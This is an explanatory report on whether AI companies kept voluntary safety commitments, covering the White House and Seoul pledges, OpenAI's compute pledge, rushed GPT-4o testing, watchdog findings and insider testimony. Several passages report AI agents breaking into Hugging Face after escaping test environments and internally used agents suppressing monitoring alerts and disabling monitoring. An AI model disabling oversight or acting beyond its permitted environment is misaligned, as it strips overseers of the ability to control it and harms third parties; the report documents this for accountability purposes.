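# Accountability and Consequences After Alleged Breaches of AI Safety Commitments

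## What AI companies promised and who could hold them to it

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. The best known include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Since 2023 these companies have publicly promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, publish the results, guard the models against theft and, in the extreme case, stop developing or releasing them. Most of these promises are voluntary commitments, meaning that no statute obliges a company to make or keep them. When the first joint pledges came in July 2023, no US statute required a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it.

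Journalists, campaigners, former employees and legislators have since accused several of the companies of falling short of their promises. The companies have usually disputed the accusation or the interpretation of the promise behind it. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that its promises about safety and security were deceptive, as Boone (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Few of the earlier accusations came close to reaching court, partly because of what the companies wrote and to whom they wrote it.

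### Pledges to governments

The White House commitments are safety pledges that leading AI companies made to the Biden administration starting in July 2023. In *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, the privacy group EPIC (2023) listed the first seven signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House (2023).

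The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the pledges as eight numbered commitments. Companies promised to red-team their systems (deliberately attack them to find weaknesses), share information, and protect model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, provide ways to recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on new models. The last two commitments are to research societal risks and to work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

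Some of the commitments are easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company runs a reward scheme for reported flaws, but it is hard to imagine what would count as failing to support work on society's greatest challenges. The reporting pledge falls in between. Companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The text sets no deadline and does not define "significant", and companies need to include dangerous-capability tests only to the extent that publishing them would be responsible. The pledge applies only to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" means July 2023, the pledge covers most flagship models released since. If it means the day of release, the pledge does not cover a model slightly weaker than the best on the market.

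The commitments contain no clause on breach. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that they called for some outside oversight but didn't detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) called the absence of any monitoring mechanism "a key design flaw".

The companies said they intended the pledges to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The Biden administration described the pledges as a first step toward binding obligations. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a preprint on AI governance, recounts that Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed in January 2025, revoked the earlier orders that had set federal AI safety requirements. The pledges do not specify whether a state law would count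 as the kind of regulation that would end them.

The second set of joint pledges is more demanding. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul hosted by the UK and South Korean governments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the Chinese company Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates among the signatories, along with the large American developers. Some press reports mistakenly date the commitments to February, possibly because the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published on 21 May 2024, was updated on 7 February 2025 to add signatories.

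*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, gives the full text. The companies agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They would set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable and explain how they chose them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below a threshold, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This promise is much stronger than anything in the White House text. Because the frameworks had a deadline, an outsider could at least see who had published one on time.

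The text does not clearly set out what happens if a company breaks a commitment. One of its three headings states that organisations "are accountable" for developing their systems safely, but the paragraph beneath it concerns "internal accountability and governance frameworks", meaning roles and resources inside the company. Signatories also agreed to disclose publicly how they carry out the commitments, with exceptions for security risks and sensitive commercial information. They agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risk, but a company could apparently satisfy this promise by stating that no outsider takes part.

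Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, said the commitments would ensure "transparency and accountability". Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, said that regulation would obviously have to accompany the voluntary commitment. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether companies were doing enough, which in effect means enforcing them through companies' reputations. When reporters asked the responsible UK department about mandatory rules, it answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

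### Promises companies wrote for themselves

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will put in place before going further if tests find each one. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023, before the Seoul summit made such documents a common expectation. Companies usually report the test results in a system card (or model card), which they publish with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards.

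The weak point is that each company judges its own risks. Under the Seoul text, a company continues "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". The text also lets a company change its approach if it explains the change publicly, and according to the 2026 preprint, companies revise their commitments unilaterally. An accusation that a developer broke its framework can therefore become a dispute over which version applied, what a phrase meant, and whether a test result crossed a threshold. The commitments give outsiders no remedy, although SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, has made part of them a legal duty for the largest developers.

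OpenAI's Charter, which was still on its website in August 2026, contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary is legally required to act in another's interest, but the Charter names nobody who could enforce the duty on humanity's behalf. OpenAI also pledged in the Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and that it would work out the details case by case. The Charter has no procedure for deciding whether the pledge has been triggered and no clause on what happens if OpenAI breaks it.

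OpenAI's more recent statements are looser. In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, chief executive Sam Altman (2026) set out five principles, none of which includes the stop-competing pledge. The nearest equivalent is that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why the principles change, but did not say whether they replace the Charter. Two months earlier, Gioino (2026) had reported in Fortune that OpenAI removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured. The Charter's section on long-term safety was still online months after that report, so OpenAI had not abandoned its written safety commitments entirely, but critics cannot be sure which document to hold the company to.

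OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its articles of incorporation, which have legal force, commit it to a charitable purpose. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opponents of OpenAI's restructuring addressed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, quotes that purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity rather than advancing "the private gain of any person". Under charity law, assets legally tied to a public purpose are a charitable trust, and a state attorney general, whom the company does not choose, can go to court to protect them. How far the purpose limits what OpenAI may do is legally contested, and the signatories were arguing one side.

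### Answerability, sanction and reputational cost

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article on European institutions, defines accountability more narrowly than everyday use does, in a way that suits the AI cases well. Under this definition, an actor must explain its conduct to a particular forum, such as a court, a parliament or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information, such as a system card, does not meet the definition by itself because nobody in particular has to scrutinise it, though a forum could use it to hold the company to account.

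Answerability means having to explain one's conduct to someone entitled to ask. In July 2024, five US senators sent OpenAI a letter with twelve numbered questions and a deadline of 13 August, asking for documentation of how the company planned to meet its White House commitments (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). Their position as senators gave the request weight, but a letter of this kind does not compel a reply.

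A sanction is a consequence that an authority imposes, such as a fine, a court order or the loss of a licence. The sanction Bonta is seeking in the November 2026 suit is an order that OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he alleges was risky. Reputational damage is the loss of customers, investors, staff or political goodwill because of what people think of a company. It can happen without any authority acting, but an authority cannot guarantee it.

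Some scholars would call it accountability when an actor reports, justifies and debates its conduct. Bovens also requires at least the possibility of consequences, though he counts informal ones such as bad publicity. Fox (2007), in *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability*, calls answerability alone "soft" accountability and answerability with consequences "hard". The distinction matters for AI pledges because most of the pressure on companies has come from people who can expose or question them but cannot fine them. Bovens points out that the forum need not impose the consequences itself. Ombudsmen and audit offices often expose a failing and leave it to parliament to act, and a reporter's story can likewise lead a prosecutor to act. But exposure relies on shame, and Fox warns that the shameless may not mind it. A developer has little to lose from a bad headline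 if its customers care far more about what a model can do than about when its safety report appeared.

Holding an AI company to a safety commitment changes its behaviour only if several things happen in order. The company has to make a promise specific enough to break. Someone has to detect the shortfall and make it public, and someone with standing has to demand an explanation. The company then has to face consequences large enough, or well enough targeted, to change what it does next. If any of these steps fails, the process usually stops there.

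Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20 percent of its computing power to safety research, even though the number makes it look like the most precise of the promises. They cannot see how the company allocates its computers, and people can argue about what the 20 percent is a share of and which research counts. The senators had to ask the company for the actual percentage. Wang and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they gave eleven signatories, including Apple, Meta and Nvidia, a score of zero on one of the White House commitments. They could judge only from public information, so a zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it never published what it did.

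The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much the wording of a commitment matters. Google made the model available to everyone on 25 March 2025 and published its model card on 16 April. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, accuses the company of breaking two of the Seoul promises. On testing before deployment, PauseAI alleges only a violation of the "spirit" of the promise, which is probably as far as the text allows, since the signatories said they "should" consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". The stronger charge is that Google would not say whether governments had taken part in testing, even when reporters asked directly. The Seoul text does call for that explanation, but it names no one who could rule on whether Google owed it at that moment or could withhold it as commercially sensitive.

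The power to penalize a company has to exist before the company breaks a commitment. Olsen's *An Interactionist View of Accountability* includes "building and applying capabilities for sanctioning inappropriate conduct" in its definition of accountability, and the governments behind the pledges did not build those capabilities. The 2026 preprint rates the voluntary commitments as failing on accountability. It adds that no accountability mechanism was triggered in mid-2024, when OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, the group working on how to control future AI systems far more capable than people. That is right about formal mechanisms but a little too strong in general, because the senators' letter followed within months.

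A voluntary promise can have legal consequences under laws that aren't specific to AI. US federal and state laws forbid materially misleading statements or omissions to consumers, and a safety promise can be such a statement. Bonta's case rests partly on this idea. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegation that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while it missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping their test environment. He also alleges a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right of the general public. No court has yet tested these claims.

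A change in conduct is the hardest part to establish, even when a company announces one. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was strengthening its safeguards and using more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI made those pledges well before California sued, and the attack itself gave it reason to tighten security, so it is difficult to say how much outside pressure added.

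### The recurring cases

Six disputes recur in arguments over these promises. Five concern OpenAI, which has made more public promises than most of its rivals and has had more insiders speak against it. The dispute over exit contracts differs from the others because none of the pledges above covers the terms on which staff leave. It matters because a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a person to criticise the company, can keep a broken promise hidden.

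| Case | Date | Promise at issue | Company's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge | Pledge July 2023; dispute from May 2024 | A fifth of its computing power for safety research | Altman said in August 2024 that the commitment stood and covered safety work across the whole company |
| OpenAI exit contracts | May 2024 | No specific pledge; senators raised the contracts alongside its public promises and mission | OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and had voided the non-disparagement terms |
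| GPT-4o testing | Launch May 2024; dispute from July 2024 | The White House commitment to test models before release | OpenAI said it cut no corners, though the launch was stressful for staff |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March–April 2025 | Public reporting, and the Seoul promise to explain outsiders' part in testing | Google called the first release "experimental" and said it had tested the model internally |
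| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Safeguards in OpenAI's own safety framework for models with high cyber capability | OpenAI disputes any breach and says it applied the "High" rating as a precaution |
| Hugging Face incident | July 2026; lawsuit November 2026 | Public assurances about safety and controlled testing | OpenAI says the suit singles it out, and points to its published reports and stronger safeguards |

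## How reporters and watchdog groups bring shortfalls to light

Someone outside the company usually has to discover that it has fallen short of a promise, and this tends to start in one of two ways. An employee may tell a reporter about something the public can't see, such as how the company allocates its computing power. Or the company may fail to publish a document it promised, which anyone who remembers the promise can notice.

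Leaks need more checking than missing documents. A reporter who hears a claim from one employee looks for others who know it first-hand, or for documents that show it, and then asks the company for comment. The company may deny the claim, confirm part of it, promise a fix or stay silent. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, a spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April 2025 that one was "forthcoming". *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) appeared a week later, when Google had still not published the safety report.

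The exchange can continue after publication. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers a complaint about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune updated the article the day it was published, moving OpenAI's statement that it had complied higher up and changing the headline to make clear that the company disputed the allegation.

Officials respond last, if at all. In late August 2025, more than four months after the first articles appeared, British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust over the Gemini report (Fortune, 2025). Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments.

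### The missing 20 percent

When OpenAI announced its superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people.

Leike gave the first public sign of a problem on 17 May, when he posted on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Goldman (2024) covered his resignation for Fortune the same day. Four days later, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to its promised share, according to about half a dozen people familiar with its work.

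The sources said OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter and gave the team far less than the pledge implied. Researchers could ask for extra chips, known as "flex" compute, between budget meetings, they said, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. According to the sources, research vice president Bob McGrew delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, helped make the decisions.

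McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on X. They thanked him and said the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work, with more emphasis on testing the models it was developing.

Kahn's sources were all anonymous, and people close to a disbanded team may well have been sympathetic to it. They told him that they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned) or both. The fear about equity was plausible, because Vox had just exposed exit contracts under which departing staff who criticised OpenAI could lose theirs. The sources disagreed about the timing of the shortages, though this doesn't undermine the main claim. Five said the shortages worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors briefly removed Altman as chief executive, while one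 said they dated from the team's beginning.

The pledge itself is harder to assess because, according to one source, OpenAI never defined how to calculate the 20 percent. It might have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken the pledge in May 2024. At 5 percent a year, it should have given the team roughly 4 percent by then.

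Kahn gave no figure for the compute the team received. A later New Yorker investigation put the share at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary and therefore a weak source. A share that small would be a shortfall if the compute was due at a steady rate, but not if most of it could be left for the fourth year. By disbanding the team, however, OpenAI ruled out giving it a large final allocation.

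Altman told senators in August 2024 that the commitment covered safety work across the whole company, but that doesn't rebut the report. Kahn's sources were talking about one team, and OpenAI had made the pledge when it announced that team. The claim that the team's requests for compute were refused doesn't depend on how the 20 percent is interpreted, and Leike had already complained of scarce compute under his own name.

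### One week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. On 12 July 2024, The Washington Post reported that safety staff had felt pressure to rush the model's tests to meet a May launch date. The report cited three people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

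The Post also spoke to a representative of the preparedness team, which was responsible for the tests. He confirmed that the evaluations took place within a single week and said that the timing had been "squeezed" but that a week was enough. In April he had agreed with company leaders, including Murati, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team carried out practice runs and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have little time to analyse the results.

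OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". She said it had run extensive internal and external tests to comply with the White House commitments, had held back some multimedia features while safety work continued, and would allow more time in future.

The Post's report has firmer evidence than Kahn's for its central fact, that OpenAI hurried the tests, because a company representative confirmed it. It is weaker as proof of a broken promise, because the White House commitments set no minimum testing time, employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and nobody quoted in the article said that the tests had found a danger. Whether OpenAI had tested too little was therefore a matter of judgement.

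Fortune (2024) later reported, from its own sources, that staff had nine days rather than a week. The difference could come from counting preparation or analysis, though neither outlet explains it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a broader change. OpenAI had once allowed months for safety testing and now gave testers days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* draws on the same report, which quoted a current tester calling the change reckless and contrasted it with the six months OpenAI had spent on GPT-4.

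### What the senators cited

The five US senators drew on both the compute and GPT-4o reports in their letter to OpenAI, sent ten days after the Post's article. In the copy that Senator Schatz's office published, they begin by saying they are writing about "recent reports", with a footnote linking to five news articles. Six of the letter's nine footnotes contain press links, to a total of eight different articles from the New York Times, Vox, the Washington Post, Fortune and Politico. The other three link to OpenAI's code of conduct for suppliers, an OpenAI page on frontier risk and the White House's summary of the 2023 commitments.

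Five of the senators' twelve questions have their own footnotes citing press reports. The senators cited Kahn's article and OpenAI's original announcement when they asked whether the company would honour the 20 percent pledge. They cited the Post's GPT-4o report when they asked whether independent experts could test OpenAI's systems before release. They also cited Vox in their question about non-disparagement agreements, a New York Times article in the question about the theft of models, and Politico in the question about early access for government agencies.

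The senators cited no internal documents or testimony that they had gathered themselves. They may have had private information, but their public case for asking whether OpenAI had kept its word came from news articles. The letter therefore has the same strengths and gaps as those articles. For example, Kahn could not establish how much compute the team had received, and the letter gives no figure either.

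### Comparing promises with releases

Watchdog groups can often work without an inside source. They save the text of a promise, wait for the company to release a model, and compare what it published with what it promised. The Midas Project, a nonprofit founded by Tyler Johnston, does this systematically and runs a public dashboard called Watchtower that records changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them.

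The simplest check is whether a company met a deadline. The safety frameworks promised in Seoul were due by February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had fallen short by the strict standard of meeting every component of the promise. Drawing on the group's findings, Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that xAI then set itself a deadline of 10 May for a finished framework and missed that too.

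Harder cases require the group to compare a rule with a test score. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes an example involving xAI, which published its fuller framework in August 2025. By her account, xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control of a system is arguably greater when it acts on its own, as coding agents do. The score exceeds the limit as written, but the framework's introduction describes the thresholds and procedures as ones xAI "may utilize" (xAI, 2025), which left the company some discretion.

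The case against Google depends more on inference. On 12 February 2026 the company released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers from this that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. That would explain the jump in scores, but she reports no confirmation from Google. Even if she is right, Google's clearest failure may be not publishing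 its tests, since it says it conducted them.

Comparing versions of a web page can also show that a company has removed a promise without saying so. In early 2025 The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had deleted several White House commitments from its website, apparently without notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour them. The deletion is weaker evidence of a broken commitment than a change in Anthropic's conduct would be.

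Because the documents are public, critics and companies can check this kind of work, but the dispute easily turns into one about wording. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it was "activating the associated safeguards" for a model with high cyber capability. When The Midas Project alleged that some were missing, the company said its framework was ambiguous. The Midas Project is also an advocacy group. Gallagher argues for minimum standards that the companies do not write themselves, so her reading of an unclear clause is unlikely to favour the company.

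The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, another nonprofit, published "The OpenAI Files" on 18 June 2025, while OpenAI was planning its restructuring. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises* (2025) says the report draws on more than 200 sources and describes "multiple failures to live up to past safety commitments". Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, found that much of the material had already appeared in the press. The sources included legal complaints, social media posts and open letters. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

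The compilation makes it easier to see how complaints about safety, contracts and leadership fit together. Repeating a news story doesn't independently confirm it, so the compute allegation still has one set of sources even though it appears in both the compilation and Fortune.

### Who exposed what

The table below covers fifteen cases from 2024 to 2026 and records who first made each one public, as far as published accounts show. Two entries need clarification. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* reports that Google gave TechCrunch its explanation about Gemini 2.5 Pro on 3 April 2025, six days before Fortune's article. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) may not have been the first complaint about Grok 4, since anyone could see that the safety report was missing.

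| Date | Case | Who first made it public | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge | Journalist (Fortune), after an insider's general complaint | Anonymous sources |
| May 2024 | OpenAI's exit contracts | Journalist (Vox) | Terms given to departing staff |
| July 2024 | Hurried GPT-4o testing | Journalist (Washington Post) | Anonymous sources and a company representative |
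| February 2025 | Late or incomplete frameworks under the Seoul commitments | Watchdog (The Midas Project) | Comparison of documents |
| Early 2025 | Anthropic's removal of White House commitments from its site | Watchdog (The Midas Project) | Changed web page |
| April 2025 | Missing safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Journalists (TechCrunch, then Fortune) | Missing document and Google's replies |
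| April 2025 | OpenAI's shorter safety testing | Journalist (Financial Times) | Sources including a current tester |
| May 2025 | xAI's missed framework deadline | Watchdog (The Midas Project) | Missing document |
| July 2025 | Missing safety report for Grok 4 | Journalist (Fortune), possibly not the first | Missing document |
| August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1's honesty score | Watchdog (The Midas Project) | Framework against test score |
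| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards | Watchdog (The Midas Project) | Framework against system card |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think evaluations | Watchdog (The Midas Project) | Framework against release |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause development | Company (Anthropic) | New version of its policy |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face incident | Victim (Hugging Face), then OpenAI | Their own disclosures |
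| October 2026 | OpenAI agents suppressing monitoring alerts | Company (OpenAI) | Its own report |

Journalists were the first to reveal the shortfall in six of the 15 cases, watchdog groups in six, companies in two and a victim in one. No government was first in any case, although the UK and US governments had both set up institutes to test AI models. By this count, journalism is an important channel but hardly the main one. Reporters were first in all three of the 2024 cases and three of the seven from 2025, but in none of the five from 2026.

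The count is rough. Another observer might leave out Anthropic's change of policy, which may not be a breach because the company withdrew its promise openly. All six watchdog cases come from The Midas Project, and for some of them the only evidence that it came first is its own account. The total also depends on what counts as a case. Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News, so the table leaves out most of the incidents he counts.

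Counting who reported each case first also understates the role of the press. Four of the six journalist-led cases concern things that no published document would have revealed. One was about compute, one about contracts, and two about the time allowed for testing. Insiders supplied the information, but reporters checked it, asked the company about it and gave the sources some protection. Watchdogs also rely on reporters. Nolan's article on GPT-5.3-Codex drew a public denial from OpenAI and a statement from the California attorney general's office, which would not say whether it was investigating.

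Companies disclosed more themselves in 2026, though not always voluntarily. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI said that its agents were responsible. OpenAI could perhaps have kept its part quiet for longer, but the attack was already public. The disclosure also let outside experts compare what had happened with OpenAI's promises. Within days, some told Fortune (2026) that the models involved may have reached a risk level at which OpenAI's policies required it to pause their development temporarily.

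### What outsiders still cannot see

Outsiders see least of internal deployment, a company's use of a model in its own work, sometimes before any public release. Without a release, there may be no system card to read and no customers to notice odd behaviour. Boone reports that in the California lawsuit, Bonta cites OpenAI's own October 2026 report that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites a later OpenAI paper that found models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. This part of Bonta's case depends on what OpenAI chose to publish about itself, whereas the senators' 2024 letter relied largely on press reports.

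The same difficulty affects oversight inside the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), which had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, reported early signs that the nonprofit was not supervising the business as closely as the agreements intended, but cautioned that much of the relevant information was not public.

Compute allocation is still just as hidden. More than two years after Kahn's article, the case against OpenAI on the 20 percent pledge still rests mainly on people who spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their equity.

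## Resignations and public testimony by insiders

The employees who told Fortune about OpenAI's compute shortage did not give their names, so readers had to trust the reporter's judgement of them. Someone who resigns in public or testifies under oath is easier to assess, because anyone can see which team the person worked on, when they left and what they stood to gain. Insiders can also describe things that leave no public trace, such as how easily an engineer could have copied a secret model.

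Insiders' accounts have limits too. Confidentiality agreements often bind them after they leave. Most saw only one part of the company, and none saw what it did after their last day. They may be angry with former managers, committed to a cause or working for a competitor. But Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, thought former staff had less reason than executives to paint a rosy picture. At a Senate hearing in September 2024, he remarked that the executives who had testified there always seemed to have "a very significant financial interest" in what they said, according to a lightly edited transcript on Tech Policy Press (Hendrix, 2024).

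### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving. He made no complaint in his post on X, and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was both safe and beneficial. Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with him, left the same week. On 17 May he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and he wanted far more of the company's effort to go into security, monitoring and preparation for the next generation of models. He also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

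Two colleagues outside the team's leadership also explained why they left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and left in April, wrote on the forum LessWrong that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, posted on 22 May that she had also resigned and shared the others' concerns. She asked for better decision-making, documentation and accountability.

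Altman agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do" and said it was committed to doing it. Neither that reply nor the longer one he wrote with Brockman gave a figure for the team's compute.

Only Leike's point about compute concerns a specific promise. Kokotajlo's prediction about how OpenAI would behave later was a reason to leave, but it isn't evidence of a breach. Sutskever's warm farewell is hard to interpret because he had helped to remove Altman six months earlier, and the exit contracts then in force gave everyone who left a financial reason not to criticize the company. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month, so he had an interest of his own, but Kahn's sources supported his claim about compute.

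William Saunders, who worked on the same team until he resigned in February 2024, also later supported him. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) told senators that the team's leaders and many key researchers resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". Saunders left before they did, but he knew the team from the inside and was willing to be named.

Leike's resignation also had the clearest consequences, since both Kahn's article and the senators' question about the 20 percent pledge followed it.

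### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of frontier AI companies, including Saunders and Kokotajlo, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Saunders attached the full text to his testimony. The signatories argued that, without effective government oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies accountable to the public. They considered ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity", and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

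An employee who reports that a company has broken the law may have legal protection, but one who reports that it has broken a voluntary commitment, such as a promise to run a test that no law requires, may have none.

The signatories asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not retaliate against critics by interfering with their vested economic benefits.
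2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns about risks with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

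OpenAI had already acted on part of the first principle the month before, when it voided its non-disparagement terms. The fourth is much more demanding, because it would require a company to tolerate the release of its own confidential information. The signatories softened it by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists, but they did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate.

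OpenAI responded that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial and that staff could already use an anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by board members. These channels meet only part of the second principle, since the signatories also wanted a way to reach regulators and an independent body.

The letter has the same weakness as the pledges it was meant to help enforce, because a company that adopted its principles would be making another voluntary promise that employees would depend on it to keep. By September, Saunders was instead asking senators for legal protection and "a clear point of contact".

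### Four insiders before the Senate

On 17 September 2024 Saunders testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, alongside Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, presided, according to the hearing's official page, *Oversight of AI* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). It was the subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in that Congress. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), Leach found that participants in the subcommittee's AI hearings from 2023 and 2024 overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. The four witnesses at this hearing had also worked in the industry but had come to criticise it.

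Saunders said that for long periods during his three years at OpenAI, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. OpenAI had promised the White House in July 2023 that it would protect its model weights. Saunders did not say when the weaknesses existed, so it is unclear from his account whether they continued after the promise.

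Saunders also said that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" in testing for dangerous capabilities, but his written statement gives no example. He said that OpenAI's new o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. This point did not depend on inside knowledge, since OpenAI had published the finding itself and Saunders had left seven months before the model came out.

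Toner said in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) that serving on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She also said that in some companies, which she did not name, launch dates determined how much safety work staff had time to do. Toner left the board in the upheaval over Altman's removal in November 2023, so she had a known dispute with him.

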